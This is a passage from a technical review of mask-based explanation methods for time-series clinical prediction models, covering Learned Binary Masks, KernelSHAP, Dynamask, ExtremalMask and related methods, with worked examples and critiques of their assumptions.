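This format suits masking in two ways. The 398 inputs include no separate missingness indicators, so a mask can't leave an indicator at 1 beside a value it has hidden. And when a mask hides a later change, the child keeps their own previous value instead of receiving the population average. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, classify Ho and colleagues' masking as static, because every hidden cell becomes zero whatever the neighbouring hours contain. That is correct for the table of changes, but on the chart,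 hiding hour 3 replaces 150 with the previous hour's value, 130, so the replacement depends on the neighbouring hours.

However, a mask can produce data that no real child could have. The Glasgow Coma Score, a measure of consciousness, runs from 3 to 15. If a child's score falls from 15 to 8 and later recovers to 15, the table records a drop of 7 and a rise of 7. A mask that hides only the drop gives a final score of 22. Similarly, hiding the start of a drug infusion but not its end gives a negative dose.

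### The search for cells to hide

The search comes from image recognition. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) describes two versions. The "deletion game" finds the smallest part of a picture whose removal stops the network from recognising the object, while the "preservation game" finds the smallest part that is enough for the network to recognise it. LBM applies the deletion game to patient records, using the risk of death instead of an object's score.

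Fong and Vedaldi allow mask weights anywhere between 0 and 1, so they can blur a region slightly. Ho and colleagues argue that fractional weights make no sense for much of a medical record. For example, one variable records only whether or not staff took a chest X-ray, and the coma score takes only whole numbers. Their final mask $M$ therefore contains only zeros, which hide a cell, and ones, which keep it. The attribution matrix is $1 - M$, so its ones mark the cells that the mask had to hide.

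An optimiser that follows gradients needs weights it can move a little at a time. LBM therefore works in two steps. The first finds a mask $m$ with fractional weights by minimising

$$f(m \odot x) + \lambda_1 \lVert 1 - m \rVert_1 + \lambda_2 H(m).$$

The first term is the network's predicted risk at all hours when it receives the masked table. The second adds up how much the mask hides across all cells, which keeps the number of hidden cells small. *Explaining by Removing*, a 2020 framework paper, describes the same device in Fong and Vedaldi's method, where a continuous mask with a penalty on the size of its weights stands in for a binary mask with a penalty on the number of hidden pixels.

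The third term pushes each weight towards 0 or 1. It is the cross-entropy between a weight and its rounded value, multiplied by $\lambda_2$. Before that multiplication, the cross-entropy is 0.69 for a weight of 0.5, 0.11 for a weight of 0.9, and 0.01 for a weight of 0.99.

Ho and colleagues set $\lambda_1$ to 0.005. If the first term of the objective is the sum of the hourly risks, hiding one more cell improves the objective whenever it lowers that sum by more than 0.005. A drop of a tenth of a percentage point at each of six hours is enough. This low threshold helps to explain why the masks for individual children involved so many variables.

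The second step turns the fractional mask into a binary one. For each hour, the algorithm picks one threshold for all variables and hides every cell whose weight is at or below it. If four variables have weights of 0.02, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.99, a threshold of 0.30 hides the first two, and a threshold of 0.60 hides the first three. The algorithm works backwards from the last hour. In each hour, it tries the weights that occur there as thresholds, runs the network for each, and keeps the threshold with the lowest loss. Searching for a separate threshold for every cell would take far longer, since a 48-hour stay has 19,104 cells.

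The equation that defines the mask requires a risk of exactly zero at every hour, which a network that outputs a probability practically never gives. In practice, the search stops when the risk is below 0.05 at every hour or after about three passes through the stay. Ho and colleagues report that it found a useful mask for every patient. The risk can fall below 0.05 in this unit because a record with everything hidden describes an average child in whom nothing changes, and 96% of the children survived. In a unit where the model gave that child a risk of 0.10, no mask could bring the risk below 0.05.

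Anyone repeating the work has to choose between two sets of settings. The main text gives 0.0005 for $\lambda_2$ and the appendix gives 0.5, a thousandfold difference in how strongly weights are pushed away from middle values. The sign of a constant in the formula for the weights also differs between the two. With the main text's negative sign and the appendix's starting values, nearly every cell would start hidden, although the text says the search starts with everything visible. Crabbé and van der Schaar wrote in 2021 that they knew of no available implementation of masks for multivariate time series and no quantitative comparison with other methods.

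### What the search gains and what it risks

Hiding many cells at once solves the problem that occlusion has with redundant measurements. If systolic and diastolic pressure give the model the same evidence of danger, a deletion mask has to hide both before the predicted risk falls, so it marks both.

Measurements that matter only in combination cause the opposite problem. If the network predicts a high risk only when heart rate and lactate are both abnormal, hiding either one is enough to lower the prediction. The penalty on hidden cells then makes the optimiser less likely to hide the other. The mask marks only one variable, although the network used both, and which one it marks may depend on small details of the search.

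The result also depends on $\lambda_1$. According to Crabbé and van der Schaar, masks with this type of penalty change with its weight, which makes them hard to compare. Ho and colleagues chose their settings by trial and error, looking at how sparse and how nearly binary the masks were. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019), a later paper on images, instead fixes the size of the mask in advance and then searches for the smallest size that reaches a required output. Applied to a deletion mask, this would let a clinician ask which 20 cells lower the risk most when deleted, without having to interpret a penalty weight such as 0.005.

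An optimiser with thousands of free weights can also find inputs that exploit quirks of the network. Fong and Vedaldi showed one mask that drew swirls along the rim of a cup instead of removing the cup, and another that put sharp marks in the sky instead of deleting a pole. To counter this, they shifted the mask randomly during the search and penalised jagged shapes. LBM does neither. Its final weights can only be 0 or 1, which rules out finely graded patterns, but its first step still searches with fractional weights, which can produce inputs such as half an X-ray.

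### Does a hidden cell explain its own hour?

Ho and colleagues interpret a zero in the mask at a given hour as a sign that the change recorded at that hour contributed to that hour's prediction. The loss doesn't support this interpretation, because a single mask has to lower the risks at all hours together.

A toy model shows the difference. Suppose a recurrent model adds up the changes in heart rate and gives a risk of 0.80 when the rate is above 135 and 0.02 otherwise. For the child in the table, with rates of 120, 130, 150 and 140, the risks are 0.02, 0.02, 0.80 and 0.80. Hiding the change at either hour 1 or hour 3 keeps the rate at 130 or below, so all four risks are 0.02. Hiding the change at hour 2 leaves the risk at hour 3 at 0.80, because the rate still reaches 140.

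Two masks therefore meet the target with one hidden cell each, and the penalty is the same for both. If the optimiser returns the mask that hides the cell at hour 1, Ho and colleagues would conclude that the first measurement contributed to the risk at hour 1. But that risk was only 0.02, and the mask doesn't lower it. The cell matters only for hours 3 and 4. Neither mask marks a cell at hour 4, although the risk is high then, because the only change at that hour was a fall in heart rate.

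The tie may not hold. If the model's risk rose smoothly with heart rate, hiding hour 1 would lower the rate at all four hours, while hiding hour 3 would lower it at only two. Hiding hour 1 would then give a smaller total risk for the same penalty. Whenever the network carries a change forward, a loss that covers the whole stay favours early changes over late ones. An LSTM's gates can weaken this effect by letting old changes fade.

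The same paper also gives a weaker interpretation, that the mask identifies the recorded changes that led to the child's raised risks over the whole stay. This interpretation does follow from the method, because hiding the marked cells together brings every hourly risk close to zero. It applies to the set of cells and the whole stay, and doesn't link any one cell to the prediction for a particular hour.

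The distinction would matter at the bedside, because a mask computed during the stay changes as data come in. In the toy example, a mask fitted at hour 2 would hide nothing, since neither risk was high, but one fitted at hour 4 might hide hour 1, and a nurse watching the screen would then see an old measurement become important.

Fitting a separate mask for each hourly prediction, using only the cells up to that hour, would make the masks easier to interpret correctly, but it would take longer. At the 4.6 minutes that Ho and colleagues report for a typical stay, 48 masks would take up to 3.7 hours, though the masks for early hours would take less time because they cover fewer cells.

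### Splitting one hour's risk among that hour's inputs

The second method in the study does tie its scores to a particular hour. It is a variant of KernelSHAP that Ferreira (2019) described in *Interpreting recurrent neural networks on multivariate time series*, a guide with published code. The standard software treated each row of a patient's data as a separate sequence, so the network processed each row with an empty memory and the scores didn't add up to its real output. Ferreira changed the code to pass along the hidden state from the earlier rows and alter only the current row, and the scores then added up to the real output.

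Ferreira also replaced the usual sample of background patients with a single row of zeros. This cut the run for 183 patients from an estimated 27 hours to about 5 for an LSTM that predicts whether patients with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles, will need help with breathing. On a small artificial dataset, the change moved the variable designed to matter most just ahead of the variable ranked closest to it.

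Ho and colleagues applied this variant to their table of changes. The risk at hour $t$ becomes

$$y_t = \phi_{0,t} + \sum_{j=1}^{398} \phi_{j,t},$$

where $\phi_{j,t}$ is the score of variable $j$ at that hour and the base term $\phi_{0,t}$ is the risk the network would have given if staff had recorded no change. Their illustration has a risk of 0.45 and a base term of 0.15. A fall in heart rate of 10 beats adds 0.25, a rise in systolic pressure of 30 subtracts 0.15, and an adrenaline dose that stays the same adds 0.20.

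The method is good at explaining when risk rises but poor at explaining why it stays high, because the base term contains all the history. In the toy model, the rise in heart rate at hour 3 gets a score of 0.78, the whole jump in risk from 0.02 to 0.80. At hour 4, the heart rate falls from 150 to 140, but the risk is 0.80 with or without that change, so the score is zero. The base term is then the entire 0.80, and the method doesn't show where that risk came from.

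Bento and colleagues criticised this design when they introduced TimeSHAP. In their bank fraud data, the latest event accounted for 41% of the score and earlier events for the other 59%, which gives an idea of how much the design can leave out.

The adrenaline score of 0.20 in the illustration cannot be an exact Shapley score under the method as Ho and colleagues describe it. The table records an unchanged dose as zero, and the method hides a variable by replacing it with zero, so hiding the adrenaline changes nothing and its exact score is zero. Ho and colleagues nevertheless treat non-zero scores for unchanged inputs as a real difference between KernelSHAP and LBM, and use it to explain why KernelSHAP ranks more drugs highly. Sampling error could produce such scores, and the averages use absolute values, which stop positive and negative errors from cancelling out. Drugs might also rank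 highly because doses had large effects at the few hours when they did change.

### Four children

To explain a period of rising risk, Ho and colleagues average each variable's scores over those hours, then divide by the largest average. For LBM, a variable's average before that division is the share of those hours in which the mask hid it. They present two children who died, chosen because each child's risk had only one large change, a rise from low to high over about 15 hours.

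The first was a 6 kg baby boy with pneumonia and acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe lung failure, caused by whooping cough. The methods marked 177 of the 398 variables (45%) as contributing to the rise between hours 55 and 70. The top variables included carbon dioxide in the breath, oxygen saturation, respiratory rate, five arterial blood gas values, temperature, heart rate and blood pressure.

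The second patient was a three-year-old girl with ARDS and continuous seizures caused by bleeding inside the skull. The rise in her predicted risk of death between hours 40 and 55 involved 188 variables (47%). Intracranial pressure ranked third and cerebral perfusion pressure, the pressure that drives blood through the brain, ranked fifth. Carbon dioxide, respiratory rate and oxygen saturation ranked eighth, tenth and eleventh.

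The network received no diagnoses, so Ho and colleagues find it encouraging that these lists match each child's illness. The brain pressures are the best evidence of a match, because most of the other top variables are measured in every sick child, and both children had failing lungs. Even the brain pressures are weaker evidence than they seem, because a child without a pressure probe has only zeros in those rows, which leaves neither method any values to mask.

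A list of 177 variables is too long to explain a prediction to a doctor, so the practical explanation is the top 20. It is also hard to judge how selective the masks were, because they can mark only variables that changed, and many of the 398 are drugs that a given child never receives. A better comparison would be the number of variables that changed in those 15 hours.

Reading single hours affects these rankings too. A change at hour 50 may have driven the rise in the baby's risk after hour 55, but it falls outside the window. A marked change at hour 60 may be in the ranking because of the risk at hour 75. Strictly, the LBM ranking lists the changes within the window that helped keep the risk up at any point in the stay.

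Two further children survived. One was a 16-year-old with a curved spine and cerebral palsy, whose risk rose between hours 150 and 165. Both methods picked out lactate, which averaged 9.2 mg/dL before that window and 24.5 during it. The other was a six-year-old girl with liver failure. For both children, the top variables were general signs of severe illness, with little that pointed to the diagnosis. Ho and colleagues find this reassuring as well. But if specific and general lists both count in the method's favour, comparing them with the diagnosis can't tell a good explanation from a bad one.

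### Sepsis, brain tumours and the whole unit

The averages for groups of patients cover each child's entire stay. To find what sets a group apart, Ho and colleagues scale the group's list of averages to length one, do the same for all other children, and subtract:

$$\tilde{a}_S = \frac{a_S}{\lVert a_S \rVert} - \frac{a_{\text{rest}}}{\lVert a_{\text{rest}} \rVert}.$$

The paper calls the results relative attribution features. Suppose heart rate averages 0.3 in the sepsis group and 0.4 in everyone else, while an antibiotic averages 0.4 and 0.3. After scaling, heart rate becomes 0.6 for sepsis and 0.8 for the rest, and the antibiotic becomes 0.8 and 0.6. Subtracting the second value from the first gives the antibiotic a score of +0.2 and heart rate a score of -0.2, even though heart rate matters a good deal in both groups.

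For the 122 test patients with sepsis, 13 of the 15 highest-ranked variables fitted clinical expectations. These included five antibiotics, three blood counts, two pressure measurements, dopamine (which raises blood pressure) and hydrocortisone. Ho and colleagues concede that the antibiotics may rank highly only because doctors give them more often to children with sepsis.

For the 112 patients with brain tumours, only 5 of the 11 features fitted the diagnosis: the two brain pressures, a drain that relieves pressure in the skull, dexamethasone and ranitidine. Dexamethasone is a steroid that reduces swelling. Ranitidine lowers stomach acid, and doctors have often given it along with steroids, so its link to the tumour is indirect.

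Ho and colleagues compare these lists with the risk factors that clinical researchers find by regression. The comparison is loose because a study of risk factors in sepsis compares children with sepsis who died with those who survived, while the relative features compare children who have sepsis with children who have other illnesses. A variable can rank high among the relative features without helping to predict which children with sepsis will die.

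The ranking for the whole unit averages over all 2,008 test stays. The two methods' top 50 lists contain these types of variables:

| Type of variable | KernelSHAP, top 50 | LBM, top 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Vital signs | 30 | 32 |
| Laboratory results | 5 | 12 |
| Interventions | 4 | 2 |
| Drugs | 10 | 4 |
| Fixed facts such as age | 1 | 0 |

The lists share 39 variables (78%). Two random lists of 50 from 398 would share about six, so chance doesn't explain the overlap. But the lists are not fully independent, because both methods hide cells by setting changes to zero, explain the same network, and average over all hours. A variable that changes every hour therefore has more chances to score in both than one that rarely changes.

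This is clearest in LBM, which ranks variables partly by how often they change. A child's age enters the table in the first hour as its distance from the average age. At each later hour it enters as one extra hour of life, which is close to zero in years. The mask can therefore usefully hide age only once, so age's mask average over a 48-hour stay can reach only about 0.02. A laboratory value that changes three times can reach 0.06, and heart rate can reach 1. These limits apply however strongly a variable affects the risk.

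The same dilution explains a contrast that Ho and colleagues noticed. Drugs and interventions were among the important variables for individual children in their dangerous hours but contributed little on average across the whole unit. Most children survived and were stable for most of their stay, so the average hides which variables mattered during a crisis.

In *Interpreting a Recurrent Neural Network Model for ICU Mortality*, the first version of the paper, Ho, Aczon and colleagues (2019) also tested the LBM ranking by training a second network on only the top 25% of variables. It performed about as well as the original. This shows that the selected variables carry enough information to predict death, but not that the first network relied on them, since a different quarter might have worked too if many variables are redundant. Ho and colleagues left the test out of the journal version,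 published in February 2021, and say there that the study is not about selecting variables.

### Speed and stability

On one graphics processor, the network took a median of about 0.1 seconds to produce all the predictions for a stay. KernelSHAP took 0.95 minutes to explain them, and LBM took 4.60 minutes. Longer stays take more time, and the interquartile range for LBM is more than seven minutes. Since the network makes a new prediction only once an hour, either method could in principle run fast enough for use on a ward.

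KernelSHAP is this fast partly because the zero baseline needs only one run of the network per coalition, while a background sample would need many. The software usually draws $2NT + 2048$ coalitions for $N$ variables and $T$ hours, or about 40,000 for a 48-hour stay, although a single hour alone has $2^{398}$ possible coalitions.

Ho and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and acknowledge several limitations. They evaluated the rankings only qualitatively, by comparing them with medical knowledge, and had no measure of whether the rankings described the network accurately. The data came from one hospital, and they had not tried LBM on other datasets, tasks or models. Both methods can reach different solutions depending on their settings. They had not tested how much the rankings change with those settings, when the network is retrained, or when a measurement differs slightly.

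That last question matters most for LBM. Its thresholds are hard, so a tiny change in one input can flip a cell from unmarked to marked. Averaging over many hours and children smooths out such flips, but a doctor looking at one child's last few hours has little data to average.

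## What should replace a hidden measurement?

To hide a measurement, a mask must replace it with something else. Learned Binary Masks put a zero in a table of changes, which leaves the patient at their previous value. Most other mask methods work on tables of values, where the replacement is a separate decision. It can be a fixed number, an average of the patient's own values, another patient's value, or a value that a second network generates. Two methods that search in the same way can mark different cells as important because they replace hidden values differently.

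### One blood pressure, seven replacements

Suppose a patient's systolic blood pressure over six hours is 124, 120, 118, 96, 84 and 82, and the unit average is 120. An explanation method hides the 84 at hour 5.

| Replacement | Value at hour 5 | If the risk changes, it mattered that the pressure was |
|---|---|---|
| Population average (zero in a standardised table) | 120 | low for this unit |
| Patient's average over the six hours | 104 | low for this patient |
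| Last recorded value | 96 | lower than an hour earlier |
| Average of hours 3 to 5 | 99 | lower than it had recently been |
| Average of hours 4 to 6 | 87 | different from its neighbours |
| Gaussian blur over nearby hours | 89 | different from its neighbours |
| Value from another patient | 131, for example | this patient's and not someone else's |

Replacing the hidden blood pressure with the population average makes it look normal, so a model that has learned to recognise shock would probably lower its risk estimate. Replacing it with the average of hours 4 to 6 changes it by 3 points, and few models would respond. Neither result is wrong, but a doctor needs a normal pressure for comparison to find out whether low blood pressure raised the risk, and an earlier value to find out whether the recent fall did.

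Replacing a hidden measurement with the patient's own average can't show whether a persistently abnormal value matters. If a patient's lactate has been 8 for two days, its average is also 8, and a mask can hide every reading without changing the model's input. *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (Enguehard, 2023) reports this problem with a GRU that predicts death in MIMIC-III. Masks that replaced hidden cells with zero, the population average, identified more influential cells than masks from Dynamask, which used each patient's own averages. Enguehard attributes this to many measurements changing little during a stay.

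The replacement also affects how large the measured effect is. Enguehard hid the 20% of cells that one method ranked highest and compared the new predictions with the old ones by cross-entropy, which rises as they diverge. Replacing the cells with the patient's own averages gave a cross-entropy of 0.118, and replacing them with zeros gave 0.318.

### Patients who could not exist

If a patient's blood pressure is 190 over 125 and a method replaces the systolic value with the average of 120, the systolic pressure becomes lower than the diastolic. No patient has such a reading, so the network never saw one in training, and training did not constrain its prediction for one. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution. A change in predicted risk could mean that the systolic pressure mattered or that the network reacted to an impossible record.

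Queen, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding Time-Series Explanations through Self-Supervised Model Behavior Consistency*, call this the occlusion problem. They argue that zeros make less sense for time series than for images, and that changing the shape of a series can affect a model as an adversarial attack does. Enguehard illustrates this with a signal that has a spike at regular intervals and a larger one at the end. The third spike is probably unimportant because it is part of the pattern. If a method replaces it with an average, the resulting gap may change the prediction, and the method would then wrongly mark the spike as important. Similarly, deleting one normal heartbeat from an ECG would create a pause that would worry a cardiologist.

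Replacements closer to the original have the opposite fault. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations* that a blurred signal still resembles the original and so still contains evidence for the predicted class. The method then treats this evidence as hidden even though it remains in the signal. In the blood pressure example, 87 and 89 are realistic values, but both still show a patient in trouble.

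### Dynamask: replacing a value with its neighbours

Crabbé and van der Schaar designed Dynamask around the idea that a value often matters because of its context. Their example is a model that recommends selling a share just after its price peaks. The model needs three consecutive prices to recognise a peak, so a method that treats each price as a separate input misses what the model responds to. Dynamask therefore replaces a hidden value with one built from the same variable at nearby times.

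They call the rule that alters the record a perturbation operator and set two requirements. The weight of a cell must control its replacement smoothly, so that an optimiser can follow gradients, and a weight of 1 must leave the value unchanged. They give three examples. One fades a value towards the average of a window around it, with $W$ time steps on each side. Another uses only the current and past values, for cases where the future is unknown. The third is a Gaussian blur:

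$$\tilde{x}_{t,d} = \frac{\sum_{t'} x_{t',d}\; g_\sigma(t-t')}{\sum_{t'} g_\sigma(t-t')}, \qquad g_\sigma(s) = e^{-s^2/2\sigma^2}, \qquad \sigma = \sigma_{\max}(1 - m_{t,d}).$$

The lower a cell's weight $m_{t,d}$, the wider the blur and the more the neighbouring hours contribute.

All three averages include the hidden value itself. With a window of one hour on each side, the hidden value makes up a third of its own replacement. Crabbé and van der Schaar set $\sigma_{\max}$ to 1 in some of their synthetic tests, so a fully hidden value still supplies about 40% of its replacement.

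The search for a mask has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_e(M) + \lambda_a \lVert \mathrm{vecsort}(M) - r_a \rVert^2 + \lambda_c \sum_{t,d} |m_{t+1,d} - m_{t,d}|.$$

The error term $\mathcal{L}_e$ measures how far the prediction for the altered record is from the original prediction, using squared error for numeric predictions and cross-entropy for class predictions. The mask should hide as much as possible while keeping this error small, so the main form of Dynamask is a preservation mask.

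The area term controls how much of the input the mask keeps. The user picks the share $a$ of cells to keep. The method sorts all the weights from low to high and compares them with a target list of the same length, in which the last share $a$ of the entries are ones and the rest are zeros. For five cells with weights 0.1, 0.9, 0.4, 0.0 and 0.8 and a share of 40%, the sorted weights are 0.0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9 and the target is 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences, 0.22, of which 0.16 comes from the weight of 0.4. The term therefore also pushes the weights towards 0 and 1.

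The last term penalises jumps in the mask from one hour to the next. Marking four consecutive hours in the middle of a stay adds 2 to the penalty, 1 for the jump up and 1 for the jump down, while marking four separate hours adds 8. Crabbé and van der Schaar treat this term as optional, for users who expect importance to persist over time or who prefer a tidier picture.

The procedure for one patient runs as follows:

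1. Choose a share $a$ and set every weight to 0.5.
2. Build the altered record, run the network and compute the three terms.
3. Adjust the weights by gradient descent and repeat, typically 1,000 times. The weight of the area term starts at about 0.1 and grows a thousandfold, so the search first finds the cells that matter and then forces a decision on each.
4. Repeat for other shares and keep the smallest share whose error is below a threshold $\varepsilon$.

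Crabbé and van der Schaar call the result the extremal mask. It is the smallest set of cells the search finds that reproduces the prediction to the required precision. The user still has to choose $\varepsilon$, and the search takes a lot of computing time. In the synthetic tests, Crabbé and van der Schaar fitted 50 masks of different sizes to each series, with 1,000 steps per mask, or 50,000 runs of the model per series.

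### Three clear marks or ten vague ones

*ShapeX* (2025) distinguishes fixed masks, where the score is the change in the output, from optimised masks, where the weights themselves are the scores. Because Dynamask is of the optimised kind, it matters whether its weights are easy to read. Crabbé and van der Schaar measure this with two quantities borrowed from information theory. For a set of cells $A$, they are

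$$I_M(A) = -\sum_{(t,d) \in A} \ln(1 - m_{t,d}),$$

$$S_M(A) = -\sum_{(t,d) \in A} \big[ m_{t,d} \ln m_{t,d} + (1 - m_{t,d}) \ln(1 - m_{t,d}) \big].$$

The mask information $I_M$ grows as weights approach 1. The mask entropy $S_M$ is largest when weights are near 0.5 and zero when they are all 0 or 1.

Suppose one mask covers ten cells, giving three a weight of 0.9 and seven a weight of 0. Another mask gives all ten a weight of 0.5. The information is about 6.9 for both, but the entropy is 0.98 for the first and 6.93 for the second. A doctor can act on three clearly marked cells but can do little with ten vaguely marked ones.

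Both quantities describe the mask, not the network. A mask that assigns weights of 0 and 1 to cells at random has zero entropy. The area term already pushes the weights towards 0 and 1, so low entropy shows that the optimisation worked but not whether the mask marks the right cells.

### Antibiotic resistance near Madrid

*Multimodal Interpretable Data-Driven Models for Early Prediction of Antimicrobial Multidrug Resistance* (Martínez-Agüero, Marques and colleagues, 2024) applies Dynamask to data from 3,158 intensive care stays at the University Hospital of Fuenlabrada between 2004 and 2020. The aim was to predict which patients would acquire bacteria that resist several antibiotics. The laboratory found resistant bacteria in 605 of the stays.

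The model was a GRU with one time step per day, for up to 14 days. Each day's inputs recorded whether the patient was on a ventilator, which families of antibiotics they received and what earlier cultures had grown. The inputs also described the patient's neighbours in the unit, including which antibiotics they received and how many neighbours had resistant bacteria. Fixed facts such as age set the GRU's initial hidden state. The AUC was 0.77, compared with 0.76 for a GRU without the fixed facts.

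The researchers used the version of Dynamask that replaces a hidden value with an average of the values from the current and preceding days. Mechanical ventilation and the number of neighbours with resistant bacteria scored highest. Carbapenems (a family of broad-spectrum antibiotics), earlier cultures with non-resistant bacteria and the total number of neighbours also scored high. Two models with built-in attention weights gave high scores to the same top two variables. Permutation selected both from the daily inputs in all five of its runs on different models.

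A moving average does not suit a yes-or-no variable such as ventilation. If a patient goes on a ventilator on day 4 and the average covers that day and the two before it, hiding day 4 replaces a 1 with 1/3, which is not a value the variable can take. If the patient has been ventilated since admission, every average equals 1, so hiding any day changes nothing. The mask's weights for ventilation on those days then have no effect on the error term and depend only on the penalties and the starting values. The first day has this problem for every variable if the average covers only the days available, because its average is just its own value.

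A high Dynamask score for ventilation can't show that being on a ventilator, rather than starting or stopping ventilation, raised the predicted risk. Replacing the input with "no ventilator" would have tested that directly. The permutation result is better evidence because shuffling can change a value that is constant throughout a stay.

### Keeping enough or deleting enough

The preservation and deletion games that Fong and Vedaldi described for images give different answers when measurements overlap. In Enguehard's notation, a preservation mask minimises

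$$\lambda \lVert M \rVert_1 + \mathcal{L}\big(f(x), f(\tilde{x})\big)$$

and a deletion mask minimises

$$\lambda \lVert 1 - M \rVert_1 - \mathcal{L}\big(f(x), f(\tilde{x})\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the distance between the original prediction and the prediction for the altered record.

Suppose a model predicts a risk of 0.60 from a patient's systolic and diastolic pressure. It also predicts 0.60 from either reading alone, and 0.10 when both are hidden. A preservation mask needs to keep only one reading, and which one it keeps depends on small details of the search. A deletion mask, like Learned Binary Masks, has to mark both to lower the prediction.

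The reverse happens with the heart rate and lactate from the Shapley example, which gave a risk of 0.60 only when the model had both:

| | Systolic and diastolic pressure (either is enough) | Heart rate and lactate (the model needs both) |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation mask | marks one, arbitrarily | marks both |
| Deletion mask | marks both | may mark only one |

If a preservation mask marks only the systolic pressure, a doctor might suspect a faulty reading, discard it and expect the predicted risk to fall. The risk would stay at 0.60 because the diastolic pressure supports it just as well. The doctor needs the deletion mask to find out which readings would have to change for the risk to fall.

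Readers need to know which type of mask a paper used, which is not always obvious. The main text of the Dynamask paper describes preservation masks, but according to an appendix, the masks for the MIMIC-III patients came from a deletion variant. This variant searches for the cells whose replacement shifts the prediction most, and its formula omits the smoothness term.

Deletion masks are also harder to optimise. Enguehard notes that a preservation mask has a clear target, the original prediction, while a deletion mask only has to move the prediction "far" from the original. Enguehard therefore trained deletion masks towards the network's prediction for a record of zeros. On synthetic data where the relevant cells are known, these masks found slightly more of them than preservation masks did but marked far more irrelevant cells.

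Preservation and deletion masks also produce unrealistic records for different reasons. A preservation mask that keeps 10% of the cells replaces the other 90%, so the network's input is mostly filler. A deletion mask replaces few cells, but its objective favours any large change in the prediction, including one caused by an impossible record.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sufficiency*, argue that most current methods look only for sufficient evidence and should also test whether it is necessary. They define a combined criterion for a mask:

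$$\mathrm{PNS}(M) = P\big(\hat{y}^{\,do(M)} = \hat{y},\; \hat{y}^{\,do(\bar{M})} \neq \hat{y}\big).$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the original predicted class, $do(M)$ keeps the marked cells and replaces the rest, and $do(\bar{M})$ does the reverse. A mask scores high if its cells are enough for the prediction and the prediction fails without them. The solution for both examples in the table is then to mark both variables. Marking the entire record also meets the criterion, so a method still needs a penalty on mask size.

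Ma and colleagues give the example of a model that detects heart attacks in ECGs. During a heart attack, an ECG can show a raised segment in some leads (ST elevation) and a lowered one in the opposite leads. In their example, either pattern alone preserves the prediction, but hiding the ST elevation changes it and hiding the lowered segment does not. Hiding the ST elevation leaves the lowered segment in place, so the prediction can only change if the rest of the recording counts against a heart attack. If two readings were truly interchangeable, hiding one at a time, as occlusion does, would make both look unnecessary.

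TimePNS changes underlying factors instead of hiding single readings. It learns a set of factors from which it can reconstruct the whole record, and how these factors influence one another over time. To test a factor, it changes the factor at one time step, carries the effect forward to later steps, converts the result back into a record and measures how far the probability of the predicted class falls. If one factor drives both blood pressures, changing it changes both. TimePNS then uses the scores to train a gate that removes unnecessary cells from an ordinary preservation mask. The quality of the explanation depends on how well the method has learned the factors, which is as hard to check as the original network.

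### Learning the replacement

Enguehard's method, which later papers call ExtremalMask, learns the replacement together with the mask. A blur or moving average draws on nearby hours, but a patient's record can contain patterns that span much longer periods, and no rule says how wide the window should be. ExtremalMask replaces the fixed average with the output of a small recurrent network:

$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x + (1 - M) \odot \mathrm{NN}(x).$$

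Training adjusts the mask and the replacement network to minimise

$$\lambda_1 \lVert M \rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \lVert \mathrm{NN}(x) \rVert_1 + \mathcal{L}\big(f(x), f(\tilde{x})\big).$$

Without the middle term, the replacement network could copy the patient's record, and the mask could then hide everything without changing the prediction. This penalty pulls the replacements towards zero, the population average, unless another value helps preserve the prediction. When Enguehard weakened the penalty to a tenth of its usual strength, the mask missed almost all the relevant cells in the synthetic data.

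Even at the usual strength, with both weights equal to 1, copying a measurement through the replacement network can add less to the objective than marking it in the mask. A pulse of 112 is 0.6 in the standardised table. Marking it adds 1, while having the replacement network write 0.6 into the cell adds 0.6 and gives the model exactly the same input. If the network is flexible enough to do this, the pulse would go unmarked even if the prediction depended on it. For values more than one standard deviation from the average, marking adds less than copying. The mask may therefore favour extreme values partly because of these penalties and not because the model relies on those values more.

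On MIMIC-III, a replacement network that reads only past values gave slightly better and more stable results than one that reads the record in both directions, which Enguehard had expected to work best. Both improved only modestly on plain zeros. Much of ExtremalMask's advantage over Dynamask on these patients therefore came from no longer replacing hidden measurements with the patient's own average, and a smaller part came from learning the replacements.

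*Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) favours learned masks for explaining predictions of organ failure. It makes the same objection to Dynamask's local averages and prefers ExtremalMask's replacements because they can adapt to the whole record. For two example patients, scores from both methods varied less from hour to hour than those of other methods and rose as the failure approached. Smooth scores are easier to read, but they are weak evidence that a method describes the model correctly, because Dynamask's objective can penalise jumps directly.

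Liu, Zhang and colleagues respond to the problem of leftover evidence with ContraLSP. It also trains a network to write the replacements, but it pushes them towards patients of a different kind. For each patient, the method takes the generated replacement and sorts the replacements for all patients into two clusters by similarity. It then minimises

$$\max(0,\; D_{an} - D_{ap} - b) + \lVert x^r \rVert_1,$$

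where $x^r$ is the patient's replacement, $D_{an}$ is its average distance to samples from the other cluster, $D_{ap}$ is its average distance to similar samples, and the margin $b$ is 1. The loss falls as the replacement moves towards the other cluster. If the clusters correspond to patients who died and patients who survived, the hidden parts of a dying patient's record come to resemble a survivor's. The cells that the mask keeps then have to maintain the high risk against contrary evidence, which is a stricter test than a neutral filler.

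The method forms the clusters without using outcomes, so they may not separate patients who die from those who survive. In an intensive care unit, they might instead separate surgical from medical patients, or patients on ventilators from those breathing unaided. The replacement would then provide a contrast that has little to do with the prediction.

ContraLSP also changes the penalty on mask size. The usual penalty adds up the weights, so ten cells at 0.1 are penalised as much as one cell at 1. ContraLSP treats each cell as a gate with random noise and penalises the expected number of open gates, whatever their exact weights. This favours masks with few marked cells and weights near 0 or 1. A small additional network learns the trend of each series and adjusts the gates to it, replacing Dynamask's penalty on jumps.

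### Hiding whole stretches

Masks with a separate weight for every cell can be hard to read and hard to search for. *CGS-Mask* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses strips instead. Each strip covers one variable for several consecutive hours, and the mask is 1 inside a set of strips and 0 everywhere else. Strips suit forward-filled data because a long enough strip hides every copy of a repeated laboratory value.

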